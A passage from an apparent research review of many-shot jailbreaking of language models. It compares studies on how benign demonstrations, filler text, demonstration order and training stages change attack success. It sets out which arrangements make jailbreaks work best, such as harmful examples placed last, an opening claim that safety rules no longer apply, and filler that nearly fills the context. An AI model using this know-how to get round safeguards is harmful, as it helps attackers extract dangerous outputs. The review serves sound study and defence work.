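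Models that accept both text and images provide similar evidence of dilution. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) attacked seven of these models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with up to 12 demonstrations. In their text attacks, four harmful demonstrations plus four benign ones succeeded less often than the four harmful ones alone in every model, by 0.6 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and up to 8 points in Kimi-VL. Some of these gaps are no larger than the stated errors of one to three points. It is also unclear how comparable the benign demonstrations are, because Zhang and colleagues describe them as reinforcing safe behaviour, for example through refusals, which would make the lower success rates less surprising.

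### A persona or shared attention

Dai and Patel attribute dilution to the model's persona. In their view, benign demonstrations reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, which refuses harmful requests even though the benign dialogues contain none.

A simpler explanation is that added benign text leaves less attention for the harmful demonstrations, because each attention head in a transformer spreads a fixed total weight over the tokens it reads. If this were the only effect, enough benign text would bring compliance back to its level with no demonstrations, but no lower.

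Llama complied with about 23% of the requests when it saw 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, compared with 34% when it saw none. Something in those contexts must have pushed it towards refusal, and a harmless persona would have that effect.

The Gemma results provide no such evidence. With the same mix, Gemma complied with between 22% and 51% of the requests, depending on the order of the demonstrations, compared with a baseline of 22%. The results of Zhang and colleagues also fit shared attention. In all seven models, the success rate of the text attacks with two harmful and six benign demonstrations was within about four percentage points of the rate with no demonstrations. But shared attention cannot fully explain the results either, because it should have produced dilution in OLMo too.

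Even for Llama, a persona is only one possible explanation, since a long context may make some models refuse more whatever it contains. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, harmful tasks followed by random tokens. With 200,000 of these tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Dai and Patel did not test for this effect in Llama, which would require replacing the benign demonstrations with neutral text of the same length.

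### Copying the format

Dai and Patel tested whether models pick up the phrasing of demonstrated answers separately from the compliance. They used 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations and began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either the neutral label "Answer:" or a short sentence agreeing to help. They then counted how often the model's responses started that way.

Llama copied the neutral opening in 86.9% of its refusals and the agreeing one in 51.5%, so about half of its refusals in the latter test began by promising to help. Gemma used the agreeing opening in 52.1% of its compliant responses but only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell in between, and GPT-OSS-20B copied almost nothing because it answers harmful requests with a standard refusal.

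Llama copied the neutral opening in 86% to 92% of its responses, and the rate hardly depended on the share of harmful demonstrations. It stayed in that range both when compliance was well above the baseline and when it was below. The model can therefore learn the format from demonstrations and still refuse more often than at baseline, so a low compliance rate does not mean that it ignored the context.

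Dai and Patel conclude that refusal works differently in the two models. In Llama, whether to comply and how to format the answer appear to be separate decisions, and the neutral opening is good evidence for this. They argue that in Gemma, a decision to refuse overrides everything else in the context.

The evidence for Gemma is weaker. Gemma copied the neutral opening in less than 3% of all its responses, so that opening reveals little about refusals in particular. The agreeing opening is a poor test of format because a promise to help contradicts a refusal. It also affected more than style, since it lowered Gemma's compliance by about 20 points but raised compliance in Llama and OLMo. A better test would use a neutral phrase that Gemma does copy, perhaps a fixed closing line.

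### Long contexts and filler

Kim and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends on the length of the context and little on its content, which is nearly the opposite of what Dai and Patel concluded. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful demonstrations, harmless questions and answers, essays, or lorem ipsum placeholder text. In other tests they repeated a single example hundreds of times. Their main experiments covered six Llama and Qwen models, with five runs over the same 50 requests.

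In short contexts, harmless examples worked better than harmful ones against Llama-3.1-70B. With harmless questions and answers, the attack succeeded on 85% to 90% of the requests after two to eight examples, on none after 256 and on 33% after 512. With harmful examples, it succeeded on 49% after two, on none after 16, on 4% after 256 and on 85% after 512, which nearly filled the context window.

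The best evidence that context length matters comes from a test that varied the size of each demonstration. Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short harmful demonstrations. The final success rates on Llama-3.1-70B were 88%, 85% and 80%, so a sixteenfold difference in the number of demonstrations had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, at 92%, 87% and 64%. But the other four models ended at 14% or less in all three versions, so a full context was not enough to make them comply.

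The results for full contexts also conflict with the claim that content matters little. The table shows attack success rates for the two susceptible models at about 128,000 tokens.

| Content | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful demonstrations | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 68% | 50% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 71% |
| Lorem ipsum as questions and answers | 76% | 10% |
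| Lorem ipsum as continuous text | 95% | 18% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% |

Harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones on both models. Lorem ipsum was very effective on Llama but had little effect on Qwen, and the essays did the opposite. Content makes a large difference, but none of the three hypotheses predicts this pattern. In an appendix on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 varied harmful demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time, while 512 copies of a single harmless demonstration succeeded 3% of the time.

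The repetition test shows that success depends heavily on the choice of example. With a single harmful example before the request, success on Llama-3.1-70B averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs that apparently used different examples. In the main test with one harmful example, the standard deviation was only about 3 points. The five runs in that test probably used the same example. If so, the error bars don't include the variation between examples, and the comparison of harmful and harmless examples in short contexts may rest on only a few examples of each kind.

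Filler had less consistent effects in other work on long contexts. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that long harmless text weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals much less when it was unrelated to the request. Hadeliya and colleagues found that filler lowered Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate from about 80% to either 10% (in their abstract) or 40% (in their main text), but made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more. Grok also stopped completing harmless tasks at that context length, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker.

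### Why the results disagree

In every test of content, Kim and colleagues preceded the demonstrations with an instruction that the model's safety rules no longer applied. This instruction probably explains the early successes. With a neutral instruction and harmful demonstrations, no model exceeded a 2% success rate with between one and 64 demonstrations. In short contexts, then, the demonstrations seem to have influenced whether the model obeyed the malicious instruction. Dai and Patel's prompts contained no such instruction that benign demonstrations could reinforce.

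The late rise also occurs with the neutral instruction. Success rose from 4% at 256 harmful demonstrations to 78% at 512 on Llama-3.1-70B, and from 10% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B. But the 512-demonstration contexts are longer than any that Dai and Patel tested. Their largest held 128 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters each, or at most about 64,000 tokens at a typical four characters per token. Kim and colleagues reached 64,000 tokens at 256 demonstrations, where success was still low.

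Both studies could therefore be right about the contexts they tested. The harmfulness of the demonstrations matters at moderate lengths, and some models fail near the limit of their context window. Kim and colleagues tested harmless text only together with the malicious instruction, so it remains unknown whether harmless text alone would cause that failure.

The choice of target requests also made dilution hard to see. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models refused without demonstrations, so compliance began near zero under the neutral instruction and could hardly fall. Dai and Patel did not filter their requests this way, and Llama-3.1-8B answered a third of them without demonstrations.

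Llama-3.1-8B is the one model that both groups tested, and their results for it differ sharply. Kim and colleagues recorded no successes with four or more demonstrations when they used the malicious instruction and the standard set of 512 harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel found 51% compliance when 48 of 64 demonstrations were harmful. Besides the difference in requests, Kim and colleagues' plain-text prompts may have contributed.

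The different measures probably explain less. Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate, for which GPT-4o labelled each response safe or unsafe. But GPT-4o was instructed to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, which is close to the refusal check that Dai and Patel used.

Safety training might explain why harmful examples did worse than harmless ones in short contexts. Kim and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 report training it against many-shot attacks. A series of harmful demonstrations could then act as a cue to refuse, whereas harmless examples would not. *PANDAS* (2025) also found that more demonstrations did not consistently help the attacker, and similarly suggests that training on attacks of one length could make a model's resistance uneven across lengths. Safety training does not explain why harmful demonstrations raised compliance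 in Llama-3.1-8B in Dai and Patel's experiments, unless it protects mainly against some prompt formats.

Zhang and colleagues found that mixing topics helped the attacker. Anil and colleagues had found the same, but Kim and colleagues had not. With eight demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues' text attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 26% of the time when all the demonstrations came from one category of harm and 42% when they came from eight categories.

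### From narrow examples to general misbehaviour

If demonstrations change a model's persona, the change should also affect its answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning can have this effect. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether examples in the context can do the same. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other topics. A judging model scored the responses, and coherent ones that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. The main comparison presented the same advice, word for word, either as an assistant's answers to earlier prompts or as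 excerpts from documents for the model to consult.

Fewer than 1% of the responses were misaligned when the advice came from documents. Presenting the same advice as demonstrations raised the rate by 30 percentage points for finance and 32 for sports. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the team repeated the analysis without those questions or any medical or legal ones. The rate for the financial demonstrations was still 29%, compared with 1% for the documents, so Gemini had learned something more general than a tendency to give bad financial advice.

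These estimates are statistically sounder than Dai and Patel's. Liu and colleagues drew ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject, and their error estimates account for similarity between responses that share a question or a set of examples. The gap appeared in all ten sets for both subjects.

In further tests with the financial advice, Liu and colleagues found that question-and-answer form had no effect when a label described the pairs as bad examples or as somebody else's case. Explicitly asking the model to continue in the same style raised misalignment from 4% to 52% when the advice appeared as a log of assistant responses, and from 0% to 68% when it appeared as documents. The same request with safe documents of matching length produced no misaligned responses, so length alone did not cause the effect in these short contexts. Gemini needed both harmful content and some cue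 to treat it as behaviour to continue. A many-shot jailbreak supplies both, because it places the harmful answers in the assistant's own turns.

Most of the other models were less susceptible. Grok 4.1 showed gaps of 11 to 13 points, and the effect in Kimi K2.5 was weaker. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often. Anil and colleagues found that the effect of many-shot jailbreaking instead grew steadily with more examples, so the two effects may not have the same cause.

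If the model adopts a persona from the demonstrations, that would explain why examples of reckless financial advice also lead to reckless answers about friendship or moving abroad. Liu and colleagues point out that general instruction following could produce much the same pattern, because the model would continue whichever behaviour it was asked to continue, harmful or safe.

The evidence of a persona is more direct in fine-tuned models. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a set of directions in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that correspond to personas and exist before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of responses. However,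 Nadaf studied changes to the weights, and it is not clear whether demonstrations in a prompt act on the same directions. Liu and colleagues looked for an internal cause of the in-context effect by altering activations and did not find one.

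## Experiments on the order and position of demonstrations

Changing only the order of demonstrations can change their effect. Researchers first measured this on harmless tasks, and some of their findings also apply to jailbreaking.

### Order in ordinary in-context learning

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. They tried every order of the four reviews. In one case, changing the order raised accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

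The order of examples mattered partly because of recency bias, the stronger influence of examples nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The bias also appeared when the model completed facts, a task in which it tended to repeat answers from its examples. Zhao and colleagues measured how much more often the model gave each example's answer than that answer was correct. The excess was about 8 percentage points for each of the first two examples, 14 for the third and 16 for the fourth.

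Recency bias does not explain all of the variation between orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues compared all 24 orders of four examples across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. How well an order worked on one model did not predict how well it worked on another, and the rank correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05. If the models had differed only in how strongly they favoured the last examples, their rankings should have agreed better. Most of the bad orders made a model give nearly every input the same label. Correcting for that imbalance raised accuracy substantially but left a large gap between orders.

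Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they changed only the order and 2.3 points when they changed only the examples. A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. That is far below the 39 points in Zhao and colleagues' example, although they had chosen an extreme case.

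Li and colleagues used at most 28 examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested larger numbers, comparing five random orders of the same examples. Order had little effect on accuracy in classification tasks, but its effect in reasoning tasks grew with the number of examples. Some of this difference may be due to the models, since the classification results are apparently for Qwen2.5-14B and the reasoning results for Qwen3-14B. A harmful request usually calls for free text rather than a label or a worked solution, so it is unclear which pattern to expect in a many-shot jailbreak.

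### The middle of long contexts

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested how well models find information at different positions in a long text. They gave models a question and 10 to 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

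This U shape does not always appear. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found the U shape in open models when the input filled no more than half of the context window. In longer inputs, the start lost its advantage, and accuracy depended mainly on how close the information was to the end. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on simple factual questions when the information was in the middle. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents in several languages, the middle was the worst position for tasks about single words and paragraphs but the best for restoring a missing sentence.

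If harmful demonstrations followed the U-shaped curve, they would work better at the start of a context than in the middle.

### Five arrangements of the same demonstrations

Dai and Patel tested the effect of order with 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, using the same requests and refusal classifier as in their experiments on content. They compared five arrangements, in which the harmful demonstrations came first, came in the middle, came last, alternated with the benign ones, or were placed at random.

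Compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last. Alternating and random orders gave similar, lower rates, and the first and middle positions gave nearly equal rates that were the lowest. All three susceptible models showed this ranking. The gap between last and first was about 35 points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. In GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly responds to demonstrations, the arrangements differed by only one or two points.

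In Llama, the order of the demonstrations determined whether they helped the attacker. With no demonstrations, the model complied with 34% of the requests. It complied with about 41% when the harmful demonstrations came last and about 22% when they came first.

The "first" and "middle" arrangements gave nearly equal results even though they differ greatly in absolute position. If the start of the context had a special advantage, "first" should have been more effective than "middle". The contexts held at most about 32,000 tokens, a quarter of Llama's window, and Veseli and colleagues found that the start still had an advantage in that range. Finding a passage and imitating a series of examples therefore seem to depend on position in different ways. In both arrangements, a long run of benign demonstrations separates the harmful ones from the target request.

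As the table shows, average distance from the request does not explain the ranking either. Place numbers run backwards from the target request, so the nearest demonstration is at place 1. The last two columns show the harmful demonstrations' share of the total influence if a demonstration's influence halves every 4 places or every 32 places. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Harmful demonstrations | Places | Average place | Observed compliance | Share, halving every 4 | Share, halving every 32 |
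|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1–32 | 16.5 | highest | over 99% | 67% |
| Alternating | 2, 4, … 64 | 33 | intermediate | 46% | 49% |
| Random | anywhere | about 32.5 | intermediate | about 50% | about 50% |
| Middle | 17–48 | 32.5 | lowest | 6% | 47% |
| First | 33–64 | 48.5 | lowest | under 1% | 33% |

The middle, alternating and random arrangements have almost the same average distance, but the middle one was less effective. If influence decayed slowly with distance, the middle arrangement would have been as effective as the alternating one. Only a steep decay would bring its effectiveness close to that of "first", as Dai and Patel observed. So if distance is what matters, most of the influence must come from the last dozen or so demonstrations.

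### Other proportions of harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel repeated the test with 16 and with 48 harmful demonstrations out of 64. With 16, Gemma showed a very strong recency bias, complying with 51% of the requests when the harmful demonstrations came last and with 22% to 32% in the other arrangements.

Llama did not fit the pattern. With 16 harmful demonstrations, it complied with 19.7% of the requests when they came first, 16.7% when they alternated with benign ones and 15.8% when the order was random. The alternating result is not surprising, because the harmful demonstrations ran out halfway and the last 32 were benign. A random order, however, puts about four harmful demonstrations in the 16 places nearest the request, so it should have worked better than putting them all first if only nearness mattered. The difference of about four points is nearly four standard errors if the responses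 are independent, so it is probably not noise. Dai and Patel suggest that benign neighbours dilute harmful demonstrations that are few and scattered.

With 48 harmful demonstrations, Gemma complied slightly more often in the alternating arrangement (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). This is only weak evidence against recency bias, because the benign demonstrations ran out this time and the "alternating" context also ended with 32 harmful ones in a row.

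### The position of a single refusal

If the last demonstrations matter most, a protective example should also work best near the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful demonstrations. They added one example of a harmful request being refused and varied only its position. The table gives the attack success rates on two sets of requests, and the reduction in the log-odds of success compared with no refusal example, calculated from those rates.

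| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | Reduction in log-odds | AdvBench | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| Start | 58.0% | 0.23 | 69.0% | 0.29 |
| Middle | 42.5% | 0.86 | 51.2% | 1.04 |
| End | 4.2% | 3.68 | 4.5% | 4.14 |

The refusal made little difference at the start of the context and almost stopped the attack at the end. Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of positions for attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. The success rate on HarmBench requests was 71.5% with the refusal at the start, 55.8% in the middle and zero at the end.

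On the log-odds scale, the effect roughly quadruples with each move of 16 places towards the end, on both sets of requests. An influence that halves every eight demonstrations would produce this pattern. Dai and Patel's results seem to require a steeper decay. Halving every eight demonstrations would give the harmful demonstrations 24% of the influence in the middle arrangement and only 6% in the first, a difference that should have been visible in compliance. A refusal may remain influential over a longer distance than a compliant answer does.

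Three positions are too few to establish a decay rate, however. For the "end" position, Chen and colleagues put the refusal example after the target request, so it was the last thing in the context before the model replied. The large effect there could come partly from the example being close to the reply and partly from it separating the request from the answer. The model might even respond to the added example instead of the target request. The comparison did not include a refusal placed just before the target request, which would match Dai and Patel's "last" arrangement. The small effect at the start is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues give 63.5% as the undefended rate for 32 demonstrations in their main results but for 64 in a later test.

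Shah and colleagues found that the position of a harmful request within a long harmless text also affects how often models refuse it.

### Consequences for measurement

Many experiments shuffle the demonstrations, as Anil and colleagues did. Shuffling prevents one peculiar order from deciding the result, but averaging over orders hides how much the results differ between them. In a test of Gemma with 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, shuffling would have given a compliance rate of at most 32%, but another order of the same demonstrations produced 51%.

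In Dai and Patel's main experiments, by contrast, the harmful demonstrations always came last. Their compliance rates for mixed contexts are therefore close to the highest among the five arrangements. Shuffling the same demonstrations would usually give lower rates, which matters when comparing their results with those of other groups.

The number of demonstrations, their distance from the request and their order are also hard to vary separately. If a researcher adds benign demonstrations after the harmful ones and compliance falls, the cause could be the additional benign material, the greater distance between the harmful demonstrations and the request, or the fact that the last demonstrations are now benign. When Dai and Patel measured dilution, they avoided this problem by putting the benign demonstrations at the front, which kept the harmful ones at the same distance from the request.

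But that choice also put the benign demonstrations where recency bias would make them weakest, so Dai and Patel may have underestimated dilution. Benign demonstrations nearer to the request might have had a significant effect in OLMo, where they found none. OLMo complied less when the benign demonstrations came last, which is consistent with this, but could also be because the harmful ones were farther from the request.

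### Distance or overriding

Two simple explanations could account for the recency bias in these experiments. A demonstration may lose influence with distance, whatever comes after it, because the model attends less to distant text. Alternatively, later evidence may override earlier evidence. A model given 32 harmful answers followed by 16 harmless ones may treat the switch as a change in the assistant's behaviour, even if it can still attend well to the beginning.

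Two papers give direct evidence that attention favours later text. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) traces part of the recency bias in two older models to the way they encode position, which raises the attention scores of later labels. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in small models the weight on the most recent words grows from layer to layer, while the weight on the first words stays low. Training may also contribute. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, found that small models trained from scratch on memory tasks developed recency bias when the task rewarded recalling the latest items.

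However, more attention to late examples does not always change a model's answers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, without chat training, labels sentences from up to twelve examples. The attention heads that look up the labels gave the last example about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first. About two dozen other heads worked against whichever label came last, and the two effects cancelled on average. Still, on half of the prompts, reordering the examples changed the odds of the correct label by a factor of more than 2.7. When Gao and Gao disabled the opposing heads, the model favoured the last label. Chat models could differ in recency bias for a similar reason, but it is not known whether such heads affect compliance with harmful requests.

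Dai and Patel's five arrangements cannot establish whether harmful demonstrations lose influence because they are far from the request or because later benign demonstrations override them. Whenever the harmful demonstrations were far from the request, benign ones stood in between, so compliance should be lower under either explanation. The similar results for "first" and "middle" also fit both explanations, since the influence may already have faded after 16 places, or 16 benign demonstrations may be enough to override the earlier harmful ones.

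The dilution results are a problem for the simplest form of both explanations. In those tests, 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations came between the benign ones and the request. If influence halved every four places, benign demonstrations followed by 32 harmful ones would have less than 1% of the total influence, and under complete overriding they would have none. Yet compliance in Llama and Gemma fell as the number of benign demonstrations grew. Some distant demonstrations must still affect compliance, unless the longer context caused the decline.

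Anil and colleagues' attack on Claude 2.0 was still gaining strength well beyond 100 demonstrations, which is also evidence against a very steep decay. If influence halved every four places, the nearest 20 demonstrations would supply 97% of the total influence of an endless series, so adding more would have little effect. Distance may matter differently in Claude 2.0 than in Llama or Gemma, but an explanation of the whole attack has to account for both the strong effect of the last few demonstrations and the continuing effect of many earlier ones.

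A model that only adds up evidence would show no order effect. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified formula, each harmful demonstration raises the log-odds of harmful behaviour by the same average amount and each benign one lowers them by a fixed amount, so all five arrangements should give the same result. Their more general formula lets a demonstration's effect depend on the ones before it, which allows for order effects but does not predict that the last demonstrations will matter most.

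Putting neutral text between the harmful demonstrations and the request would test whether benign demonstrations placed there reduce compliance by adding distance or by overriding the harmful ones. If distance alone is responsible, neutral text should reduce compliance about as much as benign demonstrations do. It should have little effect if overriding is responsible, because overriding requires contrary examples. The test would also need a control with the same neutral text before the harmful demonstrations, because some models refuse more often in any long context.

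## Comparisons of models before and after safety training

Llama, Gemma and OLMo differ in size, pretraining data and safety training, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences makes one model easier to jailbreak than another. Following a single model through its training is more informative. Developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage, and researchers can give every checkpoint the same demonstrations and target requests. If the effect of the demonstrations changes from one checkpoint to the next, the training in between must have caused the change.

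Comparing a model before and after a training stage can trace a difference to that stage but not to a specific part of it, because a stage usually combines new data, a new objective and additional training. Few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from OLMo, Anthropic's experiments on its own models, and researchers who gave Llama 3.1 some extra training.

### Imitation and preference

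Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood of an example answer y to a prompt x:

L = −log p(y | x)

For a harmful request, the target answer y is typically a refusal. Training on y raises its probability, and other answers become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target in preference optimisation as a ranking of possible behaviours instead of a single curated answer.

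DPO widens the margin between the better and the worse answer relative to a reference model, as *InSPO* (2025) explains. For a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, the loss is

L = −log σ( β·log[p(y₁ | x) / p_ref(y₁ | x)] − β·log[p(y₂ | x) / p_ref(y₂ | x)] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and is unrelated to the regression coefficient β₂ in Dai and Patel's work.

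At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of a refusal by 5 and lowers that of a harmful answer by 15. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it would be the same if the refusal had become less likely, with its log-probability falling by 5 and the harmful answer's by 25.

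DPO trains a model against specific harmful answers, whereas fine-tuning only on refusals leaves those answers out of the training data. This could plausibly teach the model to separate general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests, but the DPO loss alone does not guarantee it.

### Three checkpoints of OLMo

Dai and Patel repeated their dilution experiment on three checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. They fitted the same regression, in which a positive β₂ means that benign demonstrations raise compliance with harmful requests. The fourth column gives β₂ as a change in the odds of compliance, again assuming natural logarithms.

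| Checkpoint | β₂ | p-value | Odds multiplied by, with 32 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | 10⁻³⁹ | 1.38 |
| DPO | −0.011 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | −0.012 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, 32 harmless dialogues raised a compliance rate of 50% to about 58%. After DPO, the effect was gone. The two coefficients differ by 0.103, roughly ten times the standard error implied by the p-values. The size of this difference is evidence of a change, which a significant coefficient followed by an insignificant one would not prove on its own. A modest adjustment for repeated use of the same requests would not remove a difference that large.

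Reinforcement learning did not change the coefficient, but it lowered the compliance rate overall. The reason is not obvious, because the reward at this stage has little to do with refusing.

In their abstract, Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage that prevents benign demonstrations from increasing harmful compliance. In their results section, they write more cautiously that it "coincides with" the change, which is the right wording. The result also applies only to benign demonstrations. Harmful ones still worked on the final model, so DPO did not make OLMo immune to the attack.

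The most important missing control is a checkpoint given an equal amount of extra supervised training instead of DPO. The DPO checkpoint had more training overall than the one before it, and extra supervised training on refusals might have ended the spillover just as well.

The data changed too. The Olmo 3 training mix reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* has about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Two datasets of multi-turn conversations, with 5,000 pairs each, appear only in the DPO stage. Dai and Patel presented their demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation, so training on multi-turn conversations could have changed how the model handled those demonstrations, whatever the objective. The safety dataset CoCoNot also makes up about 1.5% of the DPO data, compared with 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. If OLMo-3.1-32B had a similar mix, the comparison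 cannot separate the effect of the DPO formula from that of the data.

The comparison also covers only one model family, OLMo, and the researchers did not examine internal activations. They leave open whether helpfulness and refusal become separate inside the model or only appear separate in its behaviour.

### Where the spillover begins

Dai and Patel did not test the base model, so it is unclear whether the spillover came from supervised fine-tuning or pretraining. Kim and colleagues provide a hint. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, meaning all the training that turns the base model into an assistant. The attack worked on the base model only when the examples were harmful. After instruction tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

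This pattern would fit a spillover that begins with supervised fine-tuning, but it is hard to reconcile with the dilution that Dai and Patel found in the same instruction-tuned model. The malicious instruction that opened Kim and colleagues' prompts in their content tests may explain the conflict. A base model has had no training in following instructions and may have ignored it, whereas the tuned model understood it. The harmless examples may therefore have mattered less than the growing ability to follow the malicious instruction.

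The Llama comparison cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that post-training went through several rounds, each using both methods.

### A controlled comparison on artificial data

Arora and colleagues compared the two objectives from the same starting point, though on a toy problem. They trained small models from scratch on sequences from five random processes, each with its own statistical pattern. One process represented the behaviour a developer wants, and the other four represented behaviour to suppress. They then trained copies of each model further, either to imitate only the wanted process or with DPO on pairs of wanted and unwanted continuations. Finally, they put examples of an unwanted process into the context to test whether this brought the unwanted behaviour back.

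After modest supervised fine-tuning, the models predicted the wanted process at the start of a sequence. They could still predict the unwanted processes once the context made clear which one applied, so the suppressed behaviour returned. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their initial predictions shifted.

DPO changed the models more than supervised fine-tuning did. It affected how well they predicted all five processes and made even the preferred one less likely, which the DPO formula permits. It also distorted the curve relating the number of examples to the probability of the next symbol. All four formulas fitted to the curves had larger errors after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning (about 0.085 of the average probability, compared with 0.07).

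These results make it more plausible that the objective itself matters in OLMo, particularly because DPO had these effects with a tenth as much data. But they are far from showing that it does, since the largest model had only 114 million parameters, there were no requests to refuse, and damage to the wanted behaviour is quite different from the selective change that OLMo seemed to show.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and personality questions. Instruction tuning lowered the probability of unsafe behaviour at the start of the context, but with enough demonstrations both versions came to treat the unsafe behaviour as the task. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the probabilities a model starts with but not its capacity to pick up harmful behaviour from examples. They infer this from a fitted formula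 that describes the data about as well as three rival formulas do, so it is one reasonable interpretation of the curves.

### Anthropic's training runs

Anil and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by tracking the power law's intercept (the starting level of resistance) and exponent (how fast resistance falls as demonstrations are added) through training.

They first looked at ordinary alignment training, with no attacks in the data. They measured the likelihood of insults at five points during supervised fine-tuning and five during reinforcement learning, and the likelihood of deceptive answers at three points during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept and left the exponent about where it was. (One figure caption has the intercept decreasing, apparently by mistake, since the main text and the falling probability of harm both imply an increase.)

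Part of the rise might have been an artefact, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a narrow set of wordings, which makes all other text less likely, whether or not it is harmful. The team checked this by flattening Claude 2.0's output distribution, using temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best temperature lowered the intercept a little, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

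The researchers next trained on examples of the attack itself. The supervised data contained contexts of one to ten demonstrations, in every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, always followed by a harmless final answer. Training ran for up to about 1.07 billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept of the power law rose again, but its exponent barely changed, and its floor, K, did not change significantly.

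Before fine-tuning, demonstrations of harmless answers made further harmless answers more likely. After enough fine-tuning, they made no difference, presumably because the model already gave such answers by default. Harmful demonstrations could still move the model away from the behaviour it had learned, at the same rate as before.

For the reinforcement learning version, Anil and colleagues used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations. When an attack worked, a preference model penalised the harmful response. After 200 steps, the intercept had again risen and the exponent had not changed. Letting attacks fill up to half of the training prompts did not change the result qualitatively.

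The researchers concluded that none of this training gave long-term relief, but they left room for a qualitatively different training method to succeed.

### Meta's claim for Llama 3.1

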